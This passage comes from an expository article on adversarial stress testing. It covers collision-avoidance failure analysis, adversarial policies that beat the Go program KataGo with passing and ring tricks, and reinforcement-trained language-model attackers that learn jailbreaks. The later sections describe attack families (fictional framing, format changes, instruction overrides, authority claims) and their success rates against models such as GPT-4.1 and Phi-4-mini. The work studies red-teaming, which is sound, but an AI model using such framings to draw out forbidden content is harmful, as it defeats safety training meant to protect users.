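The published tree has six groups of failures, and the paper describes three. In the first, one aircraft suddenly accelerates towards the other just before they pass. In the second, the aircraft cross in altitude without any instruction and then turn back towards each other. In the third, they cross while a pilot is still waiting to respond.

Lee and colleagues did not formally compare these groups with an expert's. The first and last groups closely resemble ones they made by hand in the stress-testing study, which suggests that the tree's distinctions mattered to specialists. This is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent team would be, because some of the same researchers worked on both studies and the simulations were closely related. A better test would have been to ask outside experts to sort the same encounters without seeing the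 tree.

The groups also differ in what a developer can do about them. Lee and colleagues doubt that any reasonable system could prevent the failures caused by sudden last-second manoeuvres. ACAS X could give instructions earlier as a precaution, but it would interrupt many safe flights. Crossings during the response delay are a more promising target for improvement, because the timing and direction of the first instruction affect the outcome.

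The ACAS X team used the trees to organise large sets of near collisions. The stress-testing results helped the team assess the remaining risk and formed part of the case for certification. In September 2018, the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Neither paper traces a particular design change to one of the tree's groups. According to Katz and colleagues, the team also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the data to correct its simulation tools, and a nine-month trial in ordinary operations led to further changes in the alerts.

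### Later uses and the move to text

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. The car ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, and the attacker learned to exploit this. The researchers already knew about the flaw, so the experiment is a useful check that the method can find a real cause. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applies it to software that predicts an aircraft's route. There, the method found more failures, and more likely ones, than two other sampling methods did. NASA lists a software package, AdaStress, that combines the stress testing with the decision trees.

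*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports that in practice the method also tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same types. This repetition is hard to avoid when the method rewards likelihood, because the most likely failures may all be versions of one event.

*ASTPrompter* (2024) later applied the idea to language models. It trains an attacker to draw unsafe text from a target with wording to which a language model assigns high probability. This makes the attacks more natural, but these probabilities are a poor substitute for radar records because they measure how ordinary a sentence looks, and a chatbot's users may send very different sentences.

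The lack of a simulator is a smaller obstacle, because researchers can usually send text to the target itself as often as they like. Measuring text is harder than measuring an aircraft's altitude or vertical rate, because there is no standard measure of how hypothetical a sentence is or how much pressure it puts on the target. Someone has to choose such features, and a person or another model has to label them, with some errors. Failures can also be harder to identify. A program can check whether an AI agent sent a forbidden email, but deciding whether an answer is harmful usually takes a judge that can be wrong.

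## Go: a winning trick that people could learn and repeat

In the board game Go, as in an aircraft simulator, failure is easy to define. The target fails if it loses, which a short program can check. People can also try to repeat an attack themselves, which is a demanding test of whether they understand it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human. The attackers beat KataGo almost every time but lost to beginners.

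### The game and the program

Two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid or passing. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties. Touching stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. An empty space inside a group is an eye. A group with two eyes is safe, as *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains, because the opponent can't fill both without capturing their own stones. Players call a group dead if it is still on the board but can't escape capture. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever holds more of the board wins.

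For each position, KataGo's neural network produces two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and a forecast of who will win. Before moving, the program usually searches by trying out continuations, evaluating one more position at each step. Without search, it plays straight from the network's move probabilities. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays at about the level of a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than 128 search steps per move.

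### Training an attacker that starts from nothing

The attacker was a much smaller network with random starting weights, so it had no habits of play for the training to amplify, unlike the language models in the earlier cases. The rules of Go determined whether an attack succeeded.

A random network loses nearly every game against KataGo, so at first it has almost no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo first, and moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. The attacker's network also learned to predict outcomes such as which player would end up owning each point, which it could learn from lost games too.

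Like KataGo, the attacker searches ahead. A Go program normally assumes its opponent will choose moves the same way it does, but this attacker uses a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so its plans can depend on mistakes that no good player would make. The method requires running copies of the target, but not reading its weights.

### Winning by passing

When people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. In these experiments, a stone is instead removed only if the enemy group around it could survive any number of moves in a row by the stone's owner. An empty area that borders both colours counts for neither player.

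The first attacker took one corner of the board and scattered weak stones over the rest. KataGo, playing without search, passed while those stones were still on the board. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and its corner was worth more than the area that still counted for KataGo. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

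Wang and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in KataGo rather than in the scoring, although two people would probably have awarded most of these games to KataGo. KataGo receives the rules as part of its input, its developer had trained it on these rules among others, and the researchers had switched off the optional features that make it pass as people do. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move and predicted a lead of about 135 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

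To check that passing caused the losses, the researchers added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,600 games. This is the repair test in its simplest form, since the researchers made only one small change to the target.

The weakness was also narrow. Even without the new rule, giving KataGo eight search steps per move cut the attacker's win rate to 15%, and the attacker could not beat KataGo at 32 or more steps. At eight steps, the attacker won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search as well as its network. The repair also made KataGo play worse in some positions, because passing is sometimes the right move. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker, starting from an early version of KataGo, and it learned to set up positions in which the patched program had to make a damaging move.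 That attacker lost to the unpatched program, so it was exploiting a flaw that the repair had introduced.

### Winning by capturing a ring

The researchers then trained a second attacker from random weights against the patched program. This attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large group in a closed ring and then capturing the whole group.

An expert on the team analysed a typical game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At about move 20, the attacker began to place a small group of stones, which any strong player would consider dead, in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded the group with a ring of stones. From move 74, the attacker used its apparently dead stones to help enclose the ring, which took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189. The expert thought that someone who had played for only a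 few months might have found a way to do it.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the unpatched one, so its success didn't depend on the patch. It still won 72% of 50 games when the unpatched version used ten million steps per move, which can take a good home computer over an hour.

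About 40% of the way through training, the attacker was targeting large groups with few liberties, only some of which were rings. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search. Soon afterwards, attacking rings became its usual method. Near the end of training, playing against stronger search led the attacker to set its traps further ahead, so they took more search to detect. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins against a KataGo with less search and 25 against one with much more. On average, KataGo's last chance to save itself came 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 in the second.

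### Why losing to beginners matters

General strength at Go is a poor explanation for the attacker's wins over KataGo. If it were the cause, the wins would reveal no particular weakness in KataGo. Elo ratings turn win rates into differences in strength, and a player who is d points stronger has a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A win rate of 97.3% therefore corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, with only 512 search steps, is more than 600 points above the best human. If general strength explained the result, the attacker would be over 1,200 points above the best human, who would beat it less than once in a thousand games.

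A novice on the research team beat both attackers. The ring attacker also played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats beginners, and beginners can beat the attacker, so no single scale of strength can rank all three. The attacker must be using something specific to KataGo.

The comparison is flawed because, in its games against people, the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because their attackers often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

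### Repeating the trick by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the ring attacker's games and then tried the strategy without a computer's help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program there, a version of KataGo with no connection to the team. Pelrine also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with a nine-stone advantage would win practically every game against a person or a machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search steps per move.

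Pelrine's wins show that the attack works mostly because of its general idea, which is to make KataGo form a ring and then surround that ring. The attacker might have found something more like the tiny, unnoticed changes to an image that can make image classifiers fail, such as an exact arrangement of stones that made KataGo's network fail. Someone who copied only the general idea would then have lost.

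Repeating a strategy is also a stricter test than sorting examples of it. A reader can sort an attack correctly by a superficial feature, but a player who relies on the wrong feature will lose. Pelrine is an expert and an author of the paper, though, and may have supplied skills that the description leaves out. This is less of a concern because other players have since used the trick to beat KataGo and several other programs. None of these wins explains why KataGo misjudges rings, since a player only has to know that it does.

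### Comparing the forecasts

The attacker's network also predicts the winner, so the researchers could compare its predictions with KataGo's move by move. KataGo's predicted chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before KataGo lost the ring. In some games, it swung back and forth before collapsing. The attacker's predictions were less confident and changed much more slowly.

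Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's forecasting error as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the eventual winner. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, its average error was well above its level in ordinary play until 40 or 50 moves before the end.

The comparison shows that KataGo misjudged the positions. If it had detected the danger but failed to find a defence, its forecast would have fallen long before the capture. An analyst can also use the comparison to decide where in a game to look. For ten games, the expert found the last position in which KataGo could still have won, and the team reran the search from there. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with the original 1,600 search steps, but a winning move in eight with 500,000. In five positions from games against a KataGo that used a million steps, it still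 chose a losing move after a billion.

But an analyst can't identify the cause of a failure from KataGo's forecasts alone. KataGo was just as overconfident against the passing attacker, even though that failure had nothing to do with rings. Someone who saw only the forecasts might have grouped the two failures together.

The passing attacker's score forecasts are better evidence that it could judge positions accurately than its estimates of its chance of winning. It gave itself a 98.6% chance when its true rate was 98.8%, but a network that had learned only how often it usually won would have done as well. Shortly before the end of the game, its typical error in forecasting the score was under 2 points, while KataGo's was more than 220. Even a small network can therefore learn to judge those positions, so KataGo's mistake there did not come from an unavoidable limit of neural networks.

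### Comparing the activations

To find out what KataGo was getting wrong, the researchers built pairs of almost identical positions. In each pair, they changed the colour of one or two stones, or moved a stone by one point, so that the ring was complete in one position and broken in the other. The change left the same player ahead, the same groups alive or dead, and the same best moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This comparison isolates the ring's effect from that of everything else on the board, without requiring a look inside the network.

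The researchers then compared the network's activations on the two positions. Each layer they examined has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board, and no earlier layer had a comparable difference. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, although more faintly in the one where the ring was safe from capture. They did not stand out in a fourth pair, in which the ring was already broken and the researchers swapped an irrelevant stone. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on ring positions.

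These channels clearly respond to rings, but they may not cause the mistake. Overall differences between the original and retrained versions appeared several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may only be where the problem's effect is strongest. Testing for a cause would require changing the channels directly and seeing whether KataGo's forecast improved. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening there but don't report doing so.

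David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed that the network may overcount the liberties of a group that forms a ring. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. This process stops when it reaches the end of a group, but in a ring it can go round again and count the same liberties twice, so a group with four liberties might look as safe as one with eight. This would explain why breaking the ring changes the evaluation so much. But KataGo also receives liberty counts from ordinary code as part of its input, so the network would have to make this error despite having the correct counts. The activation study is consistent with Wu's idea, but it does not show any channel counting liberties.

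### Other programs and another kind of network

Wang and colleagues also tried the ring attacker, without further training, on two other programs that play better than any human. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. On their own, these rates would suggest that the weakness is mostly specific to KataGo.

People have used the trick to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, which suggests that the weakness is common among Go programs. The trained attacker rarely beat programs other than KataGo, largely because it kept planning for KataGo's replies and couldn't adjust, as a person can, when its opponent played differently. Anyone who relied on the attacker's results alone would have badly underestimated how common the weakness is.

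The programs known to share the weakness probably all use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

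Without further training, the original ring attacker won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 search steps. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 steps. The researchers also built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that Black should win. At 512 steps, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%.

Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, since a program that learns by playing against itself may seldom meet a ring that matters. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer could fix the problem. *ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in a program that plays better than a similar convolutional one and loses less often to the ring attack, though Tseng and colleagues note that it is still vulnerable.

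### Repairs that stopped only the known forms

Once people knew the trick, they could try to remove the weakness. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring was under attack. Wu chose these positions by hand from the attacker's games and added contrasting versions with different numbers of liberties or eyes.

The original attacker had won every game against KataGo without search, but by May 2023 KataGo had been repaired and the attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired version, and its win rate rose again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later versions of KataGo. The table shows how often each attacker won against the version it had last trained against.

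| Target | Wins at 4,096 search steps | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before the repairs | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Between the December and May versions, Wu added positions from the newest attackers to KataGo's training. The December attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, but a retrained attacker won 75% of its games at the same amount of search. This higher win rate doesn't show that the repair made KataGo weaker, because the newer attacker also did better against the December version. At 65,536 steps, it won 35% of its games against that version, while the older attacker won 27%.

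All the attackers in the table captured rings, but the one trained against the December version nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because the repair had left fewer shapes that worked. The one trained against the May 2024 version used a larger, longer ring. A person would defend against all of them the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring.

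The last row comes from a more determined attempt by Tseng and colleagues. Starting from the June 2022 version, they trained the target against an attacker, retrained the attacker against the new target, and repeated this nine times. With a modest amount of search, each new target won most games against the attackers it had already trained against. The final attacker still won often, although its training used only 26% as much computing power as the target's. It also won 36% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never trained against, so the two separately repaired programs seem to share a cause of failure.

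Blocking an attack took much less computing power than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took about 18 times as much as training the targets. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, and that finding varied attacks with less computing power would help.

Two other attackers started training from an early version of the ring attacker, saved before it had settled on rings. One trained against the target from the nine rounds, found rings again, and won 81% of games at 512 search steps. The other trained against the December version of KataGo and found a different trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones where the rules against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games at 512 steps but did much worse with more search. Since both attackers had the same starting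 point, the difference probably came from the targets, but with only one run of each, it could also be luck.

Pelrine tried to repeat the new attacks by hand, and beat the December version at 4,096 steps with the larger ring on the third attempt. Winning with the more uniform ring took over twenty attempts at only 512 steps, and the win used a double threat that the attacker doesn't seem to use. The attacker may have been exploiting details that people hadn't noticed. Pelrine could make the two-stone trick work when KataGo played without search, but not at 256 or 512 steps. The description "a ring attack" was therefore enough for a person to win with the original form, but it left out something important about at least one later form.

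The passing rule completely stopped the trick it targeted because it applied to every position, however the attacker had reached it. Training on ring positions taught KataGo to handle only the kinds of ring in its examples, and slightly different rings still beat it. The retrained attackers kept returning to rings, which is consistent with the diagnosis that KataGo misjudges them. The failed repairs suggest that the fault lies in how the network judges rings in general, but neither the activation study nor the retraining has identified it precisely enough for anyone to fix it directly.

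## Microsoft's repeated training runs: how much of the strategy comes from the target

The last two Go attackers were each trained only once, so luck could explain why they found different tricks. Researchers at Microsoft have since repeatedly trained a language-model attacker under nearly the same conditions. Its strategies became less varied by almost the same amount each time, but it settled on a different mixture of them.

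### An attacker that turned to fiction

The work began with AdvGRPO, a method that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. It uses GRPO, the algorithm described in the first section, which compares each attack's score with those of other attacks on the same goal. In one experiment, the attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and the target was OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

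GPT-4.1 also judged the replies during training, rating each from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the forbidden goal (a), how harmful it was (c) and how detailed it was (d). The attacker's main reward was a(c + d)/200. A second reward depended on the attack itself, including how closely it followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions.

After training, the attacker succeeded on 79% of new goals with a single message, compared with 23% for the untrained attacker with the same instructions. A different judge, a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, scored these tests. The trained attacker also succeeded on 69% to 78% of the goals against three smaller models it had not encountered in training. Models whose safety training had been removed, but which had not been trained as attackers, succeeded on at most 23% of the goals with one message. The trained attacker had therefore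 learned something about how to attack, beyond a willingness to do it.

Its attacks had little variety, however. Almost all the samples published by Bullwinkel and colleagues frame the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The researchers tried two ways of restoring variety, both based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. The first gave the attacker a bonus whenever the entropy of its opening words fell too low. This raised the average distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34, but it cut the success rate from 84% to 73%. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. The second rescaled each word's influence on training to keep the total entropy steady, and it changed neither variety nor the success rate.

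When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the bonus had added documentaries, training courses and consultancy work as settings, alongside the novels. All of these settings use the same idea of giving the target a harmless reason to answer.

The narrowing of the attacker's strategies may also have made the target's training less effective. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small target alongside its attacker. The success rate of HarmBench attacks against the target fell from 19% to 5%, but the rate for a collection of attacks that people had shared online fell only from 39% to 24%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target had seen too few kinds of attack to resist unfamiliar ones.

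The attacker's preference for fiction may have come partly from its instructions, since they described a strategy and the attacker earned a reward for following them. The preference therefore doesn't establish that fiction is GPT-4.1's main weakness.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Tava (2026) removed this possible influence in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, but its instructions contained only the goal and a statement that the attacks were for an authorised safety evaluation. The target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and the HarmBench classifier supplied the reward.

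Tava trained the attacker three times with different random seeds. The seed also determined which 96 of the 286 training goals a run used. Each run had 24 attacker updates. After every second update, Tava trained the target to refuse attacks that had just succeeded, and mixed in harmless requests so that the target would keep answering them.

To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals after every update. A program turned the attacks into embeddings and measured the cosine distance between every two attacks on the same goal. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. If d(g) is the average distance between attacks on goal g, then

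attack diversity retention = Σ d(g) for the trained attacker / Σ d(g) for the untrained attacker.

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, which gives a retention of 0.60.

Tava then sampled new attacks from each final attacker and found retentions of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of goals on which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Tava scored these attacks against the original target, so changes in the target do not explain the increase.

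Part of the variety was lost because the attacks grew longer in all three runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings even when the untrained attacker writes them. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the retentions were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that variety had fallen, which could make the final values look lower than they would have at a fixed stopping point. However, a fourth run with the same settings, from the second study, reached 0.55 after the same number of updates, so the fall is unlikely to be luck.

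In one run, the spread first rose to 1.66 times its starting value before falling, and in another it stayed above its starting value for eight updates. A researcher who checked only the first few updates might have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

### The same loss of variety, different strategies

To find out which strategies the attackers had settled on, Tava wrote short descriptions of seven families: hypothetical or fictional framing, changes of format such as translations and lists, attempts to override earlier instructions, innocent-looking backstories, role play, disguised wording, and claims of authority. A program turned each description into an embedding and labeled every successful attack with the nearest one. It used the label "other" when no description was close enough, but this never happened in the groups of successes that Tava compared.

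The method is fast and repeatable, but an attack that combines a story with a request for a list gets only one label. The label may also depend on words the attack happens to share with a description, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

When Tava pooled the successes from all three runs, there appeared to be a clear shift from format changes to hypothetical framing, though the separate runs look less uniform. Between the first three updates and the last three, format changes fell from 53% to 16% of the pooled successes, while hypothetical framing rose from 14% to 63%.

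| Run | Final retention | Hypothetical framing, first and last update | Format changes, first and last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 18% → 79% | 54% → 9% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 11% → 63% | 70% → 25% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 12% → 32% | 59% → 19% |

The table shows shares of successful attacks. All three attackers moved away from format changes and towards hypothetical framing, so the direction is unlikely to be an accident, but how far they moved varied greatly. Someone who saw only the first run would report one dominant weakness, whereas the third run alone would lead them to report at least two, because innocent-looking backstories made up 30% of its successes, almost as many as hypothetical framing.

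The result also depends on how long training lasts. Hypothetical framing took a lasting lead at update 7 in the first run, but not until updates 17 and 18 in the others. If Tava had stopped after 16 updates, only the first run would have shown hypothetical framing clearly ahead.

These results weaken the claim that an attacker converges on the target's main weakness, because the final share of hypothetical framing ranged from a third to four-fifths across runs with the same models and judge. They support the narrower claim that hypothetical framing works well enough for this attacker to use it increasingly often against this target and judge, but they don't show that it is the target's largest weakness.

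Despite this disagreement, the three attackers' retention figures differ by only 0.02, so a researcher who compared only variety might think they had learned the same thing. Repeating a run can confirm that an attacker's range of strategies narrows without confirming which strategies remain.

Family labels, in turn, don't show how much attacks vary within a family. In a later analysis of the same runs, Tava found one in which the attacker used its families more evenly while the attacks within a family became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

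### How luck can decide which strategy wins

Tava also reports what share of all attacks, including failures, used hypothetical framing. Dividing hypothetical framing's share of successes by its share of attacks gives its success rate relative to the average. Over the first three updates, it made up 6.9%, 6.9% and 8.2% of attacks in the three runs, and 18.4%, 14.5% and 10.5% of successes. It therefore succeeded at about 2.7, 2.1 and 1.3 times the average rate.

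Of the three runs, those with a larger early advantage ended with more hypothetical framing. The two rankings would match by chance one time in six, so this is only a hint that early differences steer the rest of training. Those differences could come from luck in sampling or from the goals each seed selected.

A theoretical result explains how such a lead can grow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses among fixed options and tries only to maximise its average reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of option i and aᵢ its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. They show that the relative probability of two options changes as

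d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Each advantage is multiplied by the option's current probability, so a common option gains more than an equally good rare one. Suppose two strategies both succeed half the time, while the average success rate is 10%. Each has an advantage of 0.4. If the attacker uses the first in 10% of its attacks and the second in 5%, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.02, so the log of their ratio grows at a rate of 0.02 even though the strategies work equally well. The first strategy's lead grows faster as it becomes more common, at least until the rising average success rate has shrunk both advantages enough to slow it.

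By contrast, two equally successful strategies keep their starting ratio under the ideal policy in the first section. Training with a penalty ends at that policy, while Sinha and colleagues describe how the policy changes during training without one. Tava used a weak penalty and stopped early, so the runs are probably closer to training without a penalty. A real network is more complicated than this learner, because training it on one attack also changes the probability of similar ones.

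A stronger penalty might help, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that no fixed penalty can always prevent this concentration. Nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy if its reward exceeds the second-best's by enough, relative to the weight of the penalty. In the paper's experiments on models trained to solve mathematics and coding problems, accuracy eventually collapsed as well. Tava's attackers were still succeeding often when training ended, so the loss of variety did not show up in their success rates.

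### Freezing the target and slowing the attacker

The narrowing could also come from the target. As the target learns to refuse one kind of attack after another, fewer kinds may still work. If so, a narrow attacker would be good news, because it would mean the target had few weaknesses left.

Tava tested this in the second study with three versions of the training, each run once. In the first, the target learned alongside the attacker, as before. In the second, Tava froze the target. In the third, the target learned, but Tava halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates. The table shows attack diversity retention and the share of all test attacks that succeeded against the original target.

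| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | Success after 12 updates | Success after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target also learns | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50% | 84% |
| Target frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61% | 67% |
| Attacker learns at half the rate | 1.00 | 0.71 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker facing the frozen target narrowed sooner than the one facing a learning target, and by the end the two were about equally narrow. An attacker can therefore narrow without a learning target. A learning target may even delay narrowing, perhaps because the attacker has to keep looking for attacks that still work.

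The delay is less certain than it looks in the table. Two of the versions used the same seed and were identical for the first two updates, because the target was first trained after that. Yet their retentions after the second update were already 0.92 and 1.07, and the first update had changed one attacker far more than the other. Small differences in computation or sampling were apparently enough to make the runs diverge. Still, after 12 updates, the frozen version's retention was 0.50, well below the 0.70 to 0.89 of the four runs with a learning target and the full learning rate.

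Halving the learning rate also seems mainly to have delayed the narrowing. After 12 updates, the slower attacker had kept all its variety but succeeded in only 16% of its attacks. When Tava compared the versions at similar success rates, the slower attacker's variety was between those of the other two, so part of its apparent advantage came from having learned less.

The three versions also favoured different strategies. Towards the end, hypothetical framing made up 57% to 62% of the test attacks when the target learned, and 32% to 38% when the attacker learned slowly. The attacker facing the frozen target alternated between hypothetical framing and format changes. One run of each version isn't enough to attribute these differences to the target, because the three runs of the first study differed just as much when only the seed changed. The target could still be the cause if training taught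 the other targets to refuse format changes, which were the most common successes at the start.

Random sampling and unusually large updates don't explain the attacker's loss of variety well. Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from a larger set. The selected attacks were almost exactly as varied as the full set, so the draw is unlikely to have favoured one kind. A few updates were enormous, but the slower attacker had no large jumps and still lost almost 30% of its variety.

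### What the successful attacks had in common

The remaining step is from the judge's score to the attacker's next attacks. Tava calls successful attacks winners. The winner dispersion ratio is the average distance between winners divided by the average distance between all valid attacks on the same goals. A ratio below 1 means the winners resemble one another more than valid attacks in general do.

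In the three runs of the first study, the ratio was below 1 at all 72 updates, though these results are not independent, since each attacker develops from the one before it. In the second study, the ratio ranged from 0.70 to 0.93. It was low from the first update, when the untrained attacker had written all the attacks. Rewarding only winners therefore draws the attacker towards a narrower set of attacks from the start, and the winners among its new attacks are again more alike than the rest.

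Tava then tested whether new attacks succeed more often when they resemble earlier successful ones. For each new attack, a program found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous update and checked whether it had succeeded. New attacks succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often when that earlier attack had succeeded than when it had failed. The comparison was within goals, so easy goals can't explain the difference.

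The advantage was just as large against a frozen target, and it did not shrink after updates to a learning target. Some feature of these attacks therefore kept making success more likely. This is the best evidence in the two studies that the attacker's habits partly reflect a regularity in the system it attacks. That regularity could be in the target or in the judge, since Tava used the same judge throughout.

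The repairs also did poorly, since the advantage survived the target's training. By the final third of training, the target favoured the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the original target did, on all of the last 20 examples in each update. Yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attacks still succeeded. Each round of target training was short, with about 12 small steps, so a more thorough repair might have done better. As with the Go program and its rings, training on known examples left very similar attacks working.

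### A common opening that was only slightly better

The attacks' first four words showed the narrowing most clearly. When the target was learning, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks between updates 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% by updates 21 to 24. With the frozen target, the final share was 80% to 92%.

Over the last six updates against the learning target, attacks with the common opening succeeded only modestly more often than the rest (62% versus 52%). An attacker can thus use a pattern more than five times as often as everything else combined even when it works only 1.2 times as well.

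A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10% of attacks have a certain opening, and that each new round has the same mix of openings as the previous round's successful attacks. Between updates 7 and 12, the success rates were 35% with the common opening and 21% without it. At those rates, the opening's share would rise from 10% to 16% after one round and to 87% after eight. At the later rates of 62% and 52%, it would take 23 rounds to pass 85%. The real attacker took about ten updates, so the earlier advantage is large enough to produce the takeover if it persists.

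The opening may not cause any of the extra successes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training can spread a trait that the reward never measures, if the trait tends to appear in outputs that do well for other reasons. They derive a rule that biologists know as the Price equation. For a trait that depends only on the text, the change in its average level is

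ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures the trait in each output and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait gain probability on average. Nothing in the equation requires the trait to cause the gain. In a toy experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave each possible output a quality that determined its reward and a trait that did not. The trait became more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality.

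The common opening may not help the attacks succeed. It may spread only because it usually comes before the text that does. Researchers could test this by replacing the opening in attacks that have it, adding it to attacks that don't, and sending both sets to the same target. If the success rates stayed the same, a developer who trained the target to refuse the opening would be wasting effort.

Even the gap of ten points may exaggerate the opening's value. Tava compares attacks with and without it across all goals together, so the opening could look more effective than it is if the attacker tended to use it on easier goals. The gap could also partly reflect the attacker's skill, since an attacker that writes the same kind of attack thousands of times may become better at it.

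### Why frequency is a poor measure of severity

Suppose the developer's repair made the target refuse every attack that used the common opening. Most of the attacker's successes would disappear, and the target would look almost fixed. But the other attacks would still succeed 52% of the time, and a retrained attacker would soon use them more often. Their success rate therefore matters more to the developer than their small share of the attacks.

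The families of strategies show the same problem. In the last three updates of the third run, hypothetical framing, the most common family, made up 41% of all attacks but only 38% of successes, so it was slightly less successful than average. By then, the target had been training on many examples of it, so its high frequency was partly left over from when it worked better.

Severity also depends on how much harm a successful attack could do, which the reward doesn't measure. In Tava's runs, a mildly improper answer and a dangerous one both scored 1. Such a reward doesn't train an attacker to seek the more dangerous answer, so a developer can't tell from the attacker's habits which weakness is more urgent.

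For these reasons, each strategy's success rate needs to be measured separately, on the same goals and against an unchanged target. Researchers also have to write enough examples of the rare strategies, because the trained attacker no longer produces them. In the first study, only 20 of the untrained attacker's 624 test attacks succeeded, and none of those 20 were labeled hypothetical. Hypothetical framing made up 11% to 18% of the same attacker's successes on the training goals, so its absence from the 20 test successes was probably due to chance.

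### Could the judge be the weak point?

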